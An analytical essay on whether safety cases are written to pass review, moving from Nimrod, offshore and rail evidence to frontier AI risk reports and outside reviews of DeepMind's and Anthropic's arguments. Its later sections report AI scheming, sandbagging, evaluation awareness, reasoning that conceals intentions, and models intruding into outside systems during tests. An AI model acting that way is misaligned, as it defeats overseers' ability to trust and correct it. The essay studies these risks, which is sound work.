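Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners about how they decide whether to believe an assurance case, a broader term that includes safety cases. Twelve gave compliance as a motive, and all 19 relied on review. Some feared that recording defeaters would invite criticism. In either set of interviews, this fear is the most direct sign of the incentive in the clifftop example, where reporting a hazard makes timely acceptance less likely. The study doesn't show how often people act on the fear, and someone who writes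 a safety case to comply with a rule may also want to find hazards.

Published safety cases offer a little more support. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), researchers searched papers from 2004 to 2024 and often found partial cases that did not mention defeaters. They ended up with six usable arguments, including work of their own. But academics may leave defeaters out of a paper to save space, so this is weak evidence about the documents that regulators receive.

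### Six industries compared

In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) looked at what hospitals could learn from the car, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemical and railway industries. Experts on each industry reviewed its literature between January and March 2011, two other experts checked each review, and the findings were discussed at a workshop. Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that such quick reviews could miss material or introduce bias.

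Sujan and colleagues found signs in several industries that safety cases were being written to gain acceptance. In extreme cases, car makers produced bulky documents that did little more than comply with the letter of a standard. In defence, they found examples of "paper exercises" alongside good safety cases. Petrochemical reports often ran to several hundred pages, and Sujan and colleagues doubted whether companies would keep up the effort without pressure from the regulator. They also warned that a company might hire consultants to write a standard report, but they had not counted cases of this.

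Sujan and colleagues found even less evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Industries had adopted safety cases because stating the reasoning about safety seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. A 2006 evaluation of the British rules for major chemical sites found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. On the railways, serious train accidents per kilometre continued to decline after safety cases were introduced in 1994. The researchers thought safety cases had probably helped, but the railways were privatised at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

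Tim Kelly and Ibrahim Habli were among the authors. Both did much to develop safety case methods at York, so they had little reason to exaggerate the lack of evidence. The group suggested that hospitals use safety cases to set out their risks rather than to prove to a regulator that the risks were acceptable. Hospitals would first need an assurance that regulators would not punish them for being open.

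### Leveson's criticism and Wilkinson's reply

Hawkins describes Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. She worries mainly about confirmation bias among people who have to argue that a system is safe. MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

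*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) attracted most attention for its claim that some industries with safety cases had "experienced much higher accident rates", with offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson, the offshore official who favoured safety cases, objected in a December 2011 review (revised in 2014) that Leveson gave no source and that North Sea data did not support the claim.

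Neither Wilkinson nor Leveson could settle this with the figures they had. Wilkinson's British data began in the late 1990s, several years after offshore safety cases became compulsory, so they can't show what happened when the rules changed. Leveson's comparison is weak because drilling for oil at sea may be more dangerous than other work under any rules. Wilkinson made a similar objection to her use of American nuclear submarines as a model. One organisation runs a small number of similar submarines and can write detailed rules for them, whereas many companies operate offshore platforms that differ in design and risk.

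Wilkinson accepted much of the rest. He agreed that confirmation bias matters, and said this was why Britain and Australia relied so heavily on a regulator to challenge each case. He thought most of Leveson's recommendations were sensible, but that mature regimes already followed them. He also complained that she relied too much on Nimrod, which he called a seriously flawed model of a safety case.

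His reply is persuasive about offshore oil, which he knew well. But he had helped to develop the British offshore regime and was the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so he was partly judging his own work. He also uses Britain as an example of a mature regime, yet the Nimrod was a British aircraft with a British safety case. He could fairly treat military aviation separately, because it had different regulators from the oil industry. But if supporters set aside each failure as a bad example of a safety case, no accident could count against the approach.

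Wilkinson's best evidence was a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra for the Health and Safety Executive. It found "good support" for the view that offshore safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, so it shows what people in the industry believed more than what happened to accident rates. Its findings do fit the idea that authors learn most from their first safety case, before they have an accepted one to copy.

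### Does an argument for safety mislead its reader?

Leveson's criticism also applies to reviewers. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her as saying that a safety case draws the regulator into the same mindset as the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator should be an adversary. If so, even a reviewer with plenty of time might do worse with a well-argued case than with the test results alone.

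Others on the list were unconvinced. Peter Ladkin, of the University of Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from the same bias. Another contributor described a three-year rail project with 50 people, where the team looked for hazards throughout and the contributor checked the evidence for every closed entry in the hazard log. This contributor agreed that confirmation bias was a natural human failing, but thought it affected all kinds of regulation. The rail project shows that a team can write a safety case conscientiously, although the account comes from the person who checked the log.

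Experiments could help here, but there are few. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested whether the notation authors use affects the structure of their argument, not whether it misleads readers. Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, cited a study that he said found no role for confirmation bias in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. Even if he described it correctly, a safety case without fallacies can still omit the hazard that matters.

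Reviewers of real safety cases have other difficulties that a short exercise might not reproduce. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), they may have to extract the argument from the documents, and authors often assume that reviewers know as much about the system as its developers do. A better experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same design and test results, containing the same planted hazards, but give only one group an argument that the system is safe. If that group found fewer hazards, the result would strongly support Leveson's view.

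### Why accidents can't settle the question

The public learns far more about the safety cases of systems that failed than of those that didn't, because only an accident leads to an inquiry in which investigators can demand documents and question witnesses under pressure. In the podcast episode *Are safety cases an impending crisis?*, safety researchers Provan and Rae describe the resulting evidence as lopsided. Supporters report projects where safety cases went well, critics point to accidents, and neither is likely to change the other's mind.

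An invented example shows what is missing. Suppose there are 1,000 systems with safety cases, and eight have had serious accidents. Inquiries find that authors wrote four of those eight cases mainly to pass review. What this implies depends on how many of the other cases were like that:

| Cases written to pass, out of 1,000 | Accident rate for these cases | Accident rate for the rest |
|---|---|---|
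| 200 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 800 | 0.5% | 2% |

The inquiries would read the same in all three rows. In the first, systems whose safety cases were written to pass review have four times the accident rate of the others. In the second the rates are equal, and in the third the rate is a quarter as high. To tell the three rows apart, somebody has to read the safety cases of systems that never had an accident.

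Hindsight makes the evidence harder to judge. Once a fire has killed people, a weak paragraph about fire looks damning, while similar paragraphs about hazards that never caused harm go unread. A fair comparison would need readers who didn't know which systems had failed.

Researchers could check whether sites with generic or copied safety cases had more incidents later, because some of the necessary records exist. Rae said that the Health and Safety Executive has a huge collection of safety cases for major hazard sites, along with their review, audit, inspection and incident histories. He thought the regulator did not want to discover that it was wasting people's time and money, though this is his interpretation of its motives. Companies also have ordinary reasons to keep these documents confidential.

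### Compared with what?

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) found very little serious research on whether safety cases are worth the effort. All three worked at York, where a research group had spent decades developing and promoting the approach. Rae, a former member of the group, thought it had a conflict of interest in studying whether safety cases work, though he respected these three for their scepticism. Their conclusion is more credible because it goes against the group's interests.

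They argue for asking whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same effort, and in which circumstances. Engineers could instead follow detailed rules, for example, or run more tests. They consider whether safety cases have any effect to be the wrong question, because safety cases cost money and take up engineers' time, and so almost certainly change something.

Sujan and colleagues note that aircraft certification does not require safety cases, yet airliners have extremely low accident rates. An industry can therefore be very safe without safety cases. But aviation's rules might not make oil platforms safer, because aircraft manufacturers build many copies of the same aircraft and can learn from problems across a whole fleet.

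Habli and colleagues sketched a fairer test using aircraft software. Engineers would justify the software's safety with a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log or the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to see how well each approach helped people understand the ways software could contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation. The results might differ between a familiar braking system and new software that steers an aircraft on the ground without a pilot, so researchers would have to study both.

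Such a study would be expensive, and few managers would pay to do the same safety work three times. Habli and colleagues therefore think case studies of real projects are more practical. They want researchers to start with competing explanations of how safety cases change people's behaviour, including some unflattering ones, and look for evidence that distinguishes between them.

They also say that weak evidence doesn't mean safety cases have no value. Rae was disappointed by this, and thought researchers should assume a practice has no value until somebody shows that it does. His rule seems reasonable for deciding whether to introduce safety cases in an industry, but it is riskier as a reason to abolish them where they are already used, because nobody has shown that the replacement would work better either.

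The claim that aiming at acceptance makes safety cases worse needs the same kind of test. Habli and colleagues give the example of an effect that might appear only when authors expect a rigorous review. Researchers could follow several teams, some whose reviewer visits the site and traces hazards to test results, and some whose reviewer only reads the report. They could record how many hazards each team found while writing its safety case, and how many of those led to design changes.

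## Do AI developers face the same incentive?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called *frontier* models, now publish arguments that these models are safe enough to use. An AI developer writes the argument about its own system, as an oil company does, but it usually also decides whether the argument is good enough. Developers therefore have less reason to please a regulator than companies in industries that have used safety cases for longer. They still want to release models on time, and they want customers, employees and lawmakers to see them as responsible.

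### Who signs off

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its procedure for assessing catastrophic risk in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy is voluntary, and the July version was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Every three to six months, the company publishes a *risk report* with its argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose and whether their benefits justify it. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models.

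Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission, normally hear about this decision afterwards. A report needs their approval only when it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, looks much like a safety case. Its argument about models with harmful goals consists of eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations.

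Group Captain Baber had to deliver the Nimrod on time and also protect its safety, and the chief executive of an AI company has a similar conflict. But Anthropic gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. An Anthropic engineer who would know that a claim is false therefore has a much better chance of reading it than the Nimrod's crews had, although employees may also want the release to go ahead.

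A group of OpenAI's own leaders, called the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the company itself decides that it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

Executives do sometimes withhold approval. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training in August 2026, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was also preparing a new version of its framework. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). These pauses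 probably cost the companies money, so internal approval is more than a formality, but each company can decide for itself when to resume.

### Reviewers who need an invitation

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers see the report within a week of the board seeing it and have 30 days to comment. They can publish their disagreements but can't block a release. Risk reports don't accompany each new model, so people may have been using a model for months before a reviewer comments on it.

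Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, a private version of the August report and other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in November, but the models it covered had been in use since at least mid-July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. A regulator with that doubt could have delayed the models until Anthropic answered it.

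A reviewer who wants to be invited again also has a reason to please the author, which can reverse the usual incentive. In its policy, Anthropic asks for reviewers with incentives to be candid, "rather than focused on writing comments that Anthropic will approve of". It excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company and requires the trust to approve the choice of reviewers.

These rules seem sensible, but they are only one company's. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observed that developers usually give outsiders confidential access under individually negotiated contracts. The developer can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes, whereas a North Sea operator can't choose a more lenient regulator.

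### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. They don't need the state's approval to release the model. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to avoid lying but also to be vague, since it is hard to prove that a statement like "we have appropriate safeguards" is false.

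The European Union asks for something closer to a safety case. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a model report that explains why they consider the model's risks acceptable, when that reasoning would stop holding, and how they decided to go ahead. A developer doesn't need the office to approve the report before releasing the model, but under the AI Act as passed in 2024, the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that wants to keep selling in Europe therefore has a reason to satisfy the AI Office, much as an oil company has a reason to satisfy its regulator.

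Neither set of rules specifies much about how safe a model has to be. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that existing regulations contain few substantive standards, and that companies generally need only have some kind of safety and security policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53 and the AI Act. This may have been the best available starting point, because few other people had tried to write such rules, but it means that developers helped shape the requirements they now have to meet.

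Companies have begun to separate their legal paperwork from their main safety documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements, but it still bases its decisions on its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic says it will use separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. This separation could let companies focus their risk reports on risk, but it could also mean that regulators receive a document nobody in the company uses.

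Anthropic's own policy says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation, the company's chief executive wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

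### Compared with aircraft and railways

| | Aircraft | Railway signalling | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse approval? | The aviation regulator, before the aircraft enters service | The customer or an approving authority, with advice from an independent assessor | Mostly the developer's own executives |
| Who decides how much evidence is enough? | Regulators and published standards | Published standards, the assessor and the customer | Mostly the developer |
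| How long does an approved design last? | Often decades | Often decades | Often months |
| Where do people use the system? | In conditions that engineers can describe, with trained pilots | On a known network, with trained staff | Almost anywhere, often with no training |
| What do past accidents show? | A great deal, from decades of investigations | A great deal, from decades of investigations | Little about catastrophic harm |

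The difference in the first row weakens AI developers' incentive to aim for passing review, because they have few outsiders to satisfy. Most of the other differences make it easier for a weak argument to pass.

Standards for car electronics and aircraft software set out how rigorous safety work should be for a given level of risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves how rigorous to be. They can also change that decision later. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026, some of which revised the thresholds that trigger extra precautions.

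The changes can be reasonable. Anthropic (2026) records in its change log that it once finished a set of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, because its staff wanted more time to draw out what the model could do. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. This may well have improved the tests, and the company was open about missing the deadline. But Anthropic gave itself the extra three months, which a railway supplier would have to request from someone else.

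Short release cycles give developers more reason to avoid delay, since a month spent looking for hazards could be a large part of a model's time as the company's best product. They also make evidence go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust a model or the software around it. By August 2026 Anthropic already had two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model and was using the more capable one heavily inside the company, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

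But frequent reports also let readers check a developer's earlier claims sooner. Anthropic has to explain in each risk report how its practices have departed from those described in the last one. A company that expects to write this explanation in six months has some reason to avoid promises it can't keep.

### Learning without accidents

The aviation industry knows a lot about where its safety arguments fail. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) drew on long experience of assuring critical systems such as flight controls. They wrote that no accident in a modern aircraft has been caused by engineers failing to check that a system met its requirements. The accidents came from requirements that didn't deal with a hazard properly. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers hadn't dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

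Aviation reviewers know to spend much of their time asking whether the engineers have thought of the right hazards. People who write aviation safety cases also face the uncomfortable possibility that investigators will one day compare their work with the wreckage. No AI model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that risk reports mainly discuss, so careful and overconfident arguments both look correct so far.

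Smaller incidents partly make up for this. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low", citing cybersecurity incidents that involved its models. Accidents are supposed to lead to revisions like this, but an incident in which a model breaks into a company's computers is little evidence of how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon.

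Bloomfield and Rushby also thought AI developers had weaker tools than aircraft engineers. Aircraft engineers can usually explain how a system works and describe the conditions it will meet. Nobody understands a large AI model this way, and its developer can't list everything people will do with it. Developers therefore rely on tests such as *red-teaming*, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby said these tests deliver "very low confidence".

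An example in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* shows how demanding a strong argument would be. In it, a small part of an argument about cyberattacks has seven components that all have to hold. If the components are independent, being 95% confident in the conclusion requires being about 99.3% confident in each one, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Some of the components are predictions, such as that executives would take a profitable model offline within a day, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure of that.

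Polishing a safety case is more tempting for an AI developer than for an engineer. An engineer who is unsure about a railing can test more posts until she has a strong case. An AI developer might do everything it knows how to do and still have a weak one. It can then admit this and alarm some readers, or describe the same evidence more confidently.

### Arguments that begin after training

AI researchers borrowed the idea of a safety case from older industries in about 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reviewed this work in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and thought it left out much of what made safety cases useful. In the older tradition, engineers start the safety case early, use it to shape the design, and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release.

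Feakins and colleagues compared AI safety cases with the safety argument for an aircraft engine. An engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. Many AI safety cases instead argue that a model is safe because its developer tested it and found no serious problem. Readers learn little about the developer's earlier decisions, such as whether to remove material about dangerous chemicals from the training data.

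This resembles Kelly's apologetic safety case. An AI developer is in a slightly better position than the engineers he described, because adding filters or training a model further is much easier than moving a hot pipe. Still, by release day, the people writing the argument know that the company has spent a great deal of money on the model.

Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what their authors already wanted to do. They don't accuse the researchers of intending this, and they consider many of the tests rigorous. Their criticism applies mainly to research papers and outlines, so it is less clear how well it fits what companies do now. Anthropic's August report covers models in use inside the company as well as released ones, and one of its sub-claims is about whether training could have produced hidden harmful goals.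 The report therefore covers at least part of the earlier history that Feakins and colleagues found missing.

Bloomfield and Rushby criticized the company and government frameworks they examined in 2024 for proposing to fix problems mainly by adjusting the AI model itself, an approach they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. They wanted separate protective systems around the model as well. They also expected new companies to feel pressure to copy existing frameworks instead of thinking the problem through, as people writing older safety cases had copied the last one that passed.

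### What replaces acceptance when nobody can refuse?

Suppose the clifftop path belongs to a private owner, who can open it without anyone's permission. In the earlier example, the engineer polished the safety case because this gave him the best chance of timely acceptance. The owner's path will open no matter what he writes, so he gains nothing by polishing. If the owner asks him to spend the week searching for rusted bolts, he might as well do it.

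But the owner may not ask the engineer to look for rust. If the engineer finds any, the owner will have to choose between opening a path he knows is dangerous and opening late, while the path across the bay takes the summer visitors. Competition can therefore discourage a developer from searching for hazards even if no regulator penalises it for reporting them. Without a reviewer, there is less reason to write a misleading document, but there is also nobody to catch a hazard that the developer's own engineers missed.

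Publishing the safety case also puts the owner's reputation at stake. Reputation is a vaguer target than acceptance, because no single person decides it on a particular date and readers want different things. A safety researcher may admire a company for admitting a mistake, while a customer may remember only the mistake.

In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had left filters against bioweapons questions switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months, and it lowered a verdict it had given in February. The disclosure led to an article headlined *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). That headline would not have appeared that day if Anthropic had said nothing. Such a headline is the same kind of penalty that discouraged the clifftop engineer from reporting hazards.

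Anthropic disclosed the lapse anyway, which is some evidence that it was not writing only to look good. But keeping the lapse secret would have been risky, which weakens that evidence. At least 200 employees were due to read the full report, and a leak would probably have looked worse than disclosure.

Most people will also judge a risk report without reading it. The August report is 186 pages long, which takes more than nine hours to read at three minutes a page. People with less time will see the rating, perhaps a news story, and that the company published a long report. A developer that cared only about its reputation could concentrate on those.

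Even with no one to impress, developers can also mislead themselves through motivated reasoning, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns about. For example, developers who expect a model to be harmless may test it on tasks that are unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability. The paper also estimates a 66% chance that pressure on evaluators would bias the choice of tasks in one safety case argument. That figure came from 50 simulated experts, all run on one small OpenAI model, so it is weak evidence about real evaluators.

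Brundage and colleagues name Goodhart's law as one of two main dangers for AI auditing. They are warning about a system that mostly doesn't exist yet, and they offer no evidence of how often AI developers already tailor their work to pass review. Their warning matters most if governments give outside reviewers the power to refuse approval. Such reviewers could catch more hazards, but developers would then have a much stronger reason to learn what those reviewers like.

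### The developers' own reasons

Anthropic explained its first reports of this kind as a way to find things out. Its earlier policy required a written case about the dangers of misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) once a model could automate a certain amount of AI research. In February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point. But it said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. If the company had only wanted to satisfy its own rules, it could have stopped at the favourable judgement.

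Anthropic also says it wants its risk reports to be direct and candid, and that it will put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. It hopes that the public goals in its safety plans will force different teams to do work that may conflict with commercial priorities. This resembles Lord Cullen's hope that operators would demonstrate safety to themselves. OpenAI lists building trust as an aim of its framework, alongside safeguarding against severe harm. It wants people to be confident that it is managing risk effectively. That is reasonable, but it means the company has to show safety as well as achieve it, as under the old air traffic rules.

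All of these reasons come from documents that the companies wrote for the public, so they are weak evidence of motives. A remark by the person who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy is more revealing. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* welcomes the end of some old requirements "that I felt were distorting our safety efforts". No regulator had imposed these requirements, so if the remark is right, a company can put meeting a target ahead of safety even when it set the target itself and could change it at any time. This is one insider's opinion, though, and the same person had spent about a year arguing for the change, which gave them a reason to emphasise the old policy's faults.

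## What have outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety arguments?

Outside reviews of safety arguments are more useful than a company's own account of why it writes risk reports, which can't show whether the company is trying to learn about risk or to look responsible. Few such reviews exist. In April 2026, six people reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. The reviewers found serious gaps in both companies' arguments, although METR usually agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

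### The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro addressed *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind's researchers argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm even if it had such aims. They did not try to show that it had none, which would be very hard.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the two branches of this argument. In the first, DeepMind claimed that to cause severe harm, a model would need to be as good as the most skilled humans at acting without its overseers noticing (*stealth*), and to know enough about itself and its surroundings to use that knowledge (*situational awareness*). In the second, DeepMind cited Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results on tests of these abilities to claim that the model lacked at least one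 of them.

If both claims are true, the conclusion follows. A burglar who needs both a key and an alarm code can't get in with only one. But the reviewers thought that one of the two abilities alone might be enough to cause severe harm in some circumstances, so they wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both.

### Four person-months and little contact

The six reviewers came from an AI governance programme, a London university and an AI safety organisation. Each worked about one day a week for three months, which adds up to roughly four person-months across the group. Some had never worked on a safety case before, while Robin Bloomfield had helped create Assurance 2.0, the method they used.

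Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then examined what the case covered and which decision it was meant to support, checked its logic, and built a model of the system. They brainstormed ways the system could cause severe harm and developed four of them in detail. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters, and then criticised the other's list. Others checked whether DeepMind's cited sources supported its claims. Finally, the team wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the safety case did not justify its conclusion.

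DeepMind explained what it meant by the main claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers had to work from published documents. They acknowledge that DeepMind may have had a hazard analysis that would have answered some of their objections.

Many of the problems were obvious on the first reading, a week after the team had studied the method. The reviewers thought they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind. Instead, they spent much of their time working out what DeepMind might have meant.

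### Undefined harm in an undefined setting

DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the safety case did not define severe harm. In another paper, DeepMind had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a definition to continue, so they chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

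It was also unclear which system the claim was about. A company that uses a model for real work usually connects it to other software, gives it memory, and has people and monitoring programs check what it does. The reviewers described such a system as having 11 components. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model itself, so they didn't show how it would behave as part of the whole system.

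The safety case was for "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain services that billions of people rely on. Test results that are good enough for a small research team might be far from good enough for the whole company.

DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but gave no measurable sign that would show when the argument had stopped holding. DeepMind was also working to improve some of the abilities that the model had to lack for the argument to hold, because a model is more useful when it plans well and understands its situation. The review appeared about a year after the safety case, too late to affect any release that the case could have supported.

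### Comparing a model with an employee

DeepMind justified its high stealth threshold by comparing AI with its own staff. It reasoned that ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those employees to succeed at sabotage. DeepMind listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this in its diagram of the argument. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph that they called "an intuitive analogy".

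The analogy assumes that oversight has prevented employees from causing severe harm in the past, that companies watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch staff, and that AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind had itself raised doubts about the last two assumptions, because AI systems can work much faster than people and companies have economic reasons to watch them less closely.

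The reviewers offered two counter-examples to the first assumption, both software failures that caused large losses without any stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

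The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also object that both incidents were accidents, while its paper was about deliberate, covert harm, but the paper's main claim was broad enough to include accidents. The objection also does little to weaken the analogy, since checks that let through a disastrous mistake can't be relied on to stop sabotage.

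### What the tests could show

The reviewers judged how strongly each group of test results supported DeepMind's claims, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They did not publish numerical estimates because these would have been too subjective. For both abilities, they found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly at the kind of task tested, but only weak support for the claim DeepMind needed, which was that the model lacked the ability in real use.

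DeepMind had run 11 tests of situational awareness. Nine of them checked whether the model noticed that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers thought there were only about three different tests. A model that fully understood its situation might still fail if it was bad at using tools or gave up easily. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers thought that two gave meaningful support and that two others were weak evidence against the claim. DeepMind had acknowledged some weaknesses, describing one of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary" and warning readers to treat its comparisons with human performance cautiously.

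The first counter-case questions relying on tests like these. A model might *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than it can, so a low score shows only the least it is able to do. The reviewers also noted that engineers of safety-critical systems often have to show that the chance of a dangerous failure is around one in a billion. The reviewers knew of no way to show this just by testing a system from the outside. This is a very high standard for any AI developer, but DeepMind had not argued for a lower one.

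The second counter-case is that DeepMind relied on human oversight without describing it. Readers could not tell who would check the model's work and how quickly, or who could shut the model down. The third is that testing the product is not enough, however good the tests are. In aviation and nuclear power, companies also have to show that they control changes to the system, employ competent people and can resist commercial pressure. None of the three counter-cases includes a claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

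The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they judged a research paper by the standards of a deployment decision. Most research papers would do badly under such a review. But several of the main findings don't depend on the reviewers' attitude, because anyone can check whether the paper defines severe harm or count how many of its tests are alike.

### What changed when METR asked questions

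METR had much more contact with the authors when it reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says METR's staff saw the unredacted report, an internal team's criticism of it and samples of test data. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

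One assumption was about the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions, but it is less informative if training has rewarded the model for leaving such signs out. Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount of this training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Readers could not have discovered this mistake from the public report alone.

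METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It interviewed only one before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and the company's.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but it had three significant objections. First, the model might have learned to conceal bad intentions without writing anything about them. Second, the model might be able to tell when it was being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behave better as a result. METR thought Anthropic was too confident that this had not distorted its results. Third, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

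An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The published version lists nine minor issues and three significant ones, and some of these were new. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information before publication, but METR says this did not change any of the review's conclusions.

### Later reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again objected that Anthropic had not studied evaluation awareness deeply enough. Its second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was a small survey of employees, which METR did not trust to pick up worrying new abilities. Anthropic had claimed that the model was very unlikely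 to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests, and METR marked its view of this claim as "uncertain".

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion more than with its argument. It said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence Anthropic could not have had when it released the model.

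The model's record was also worse than people had thought. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's real computer system during a test in January. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records for incidents like this but missed the relevant ones. Its staff found them only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. They then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

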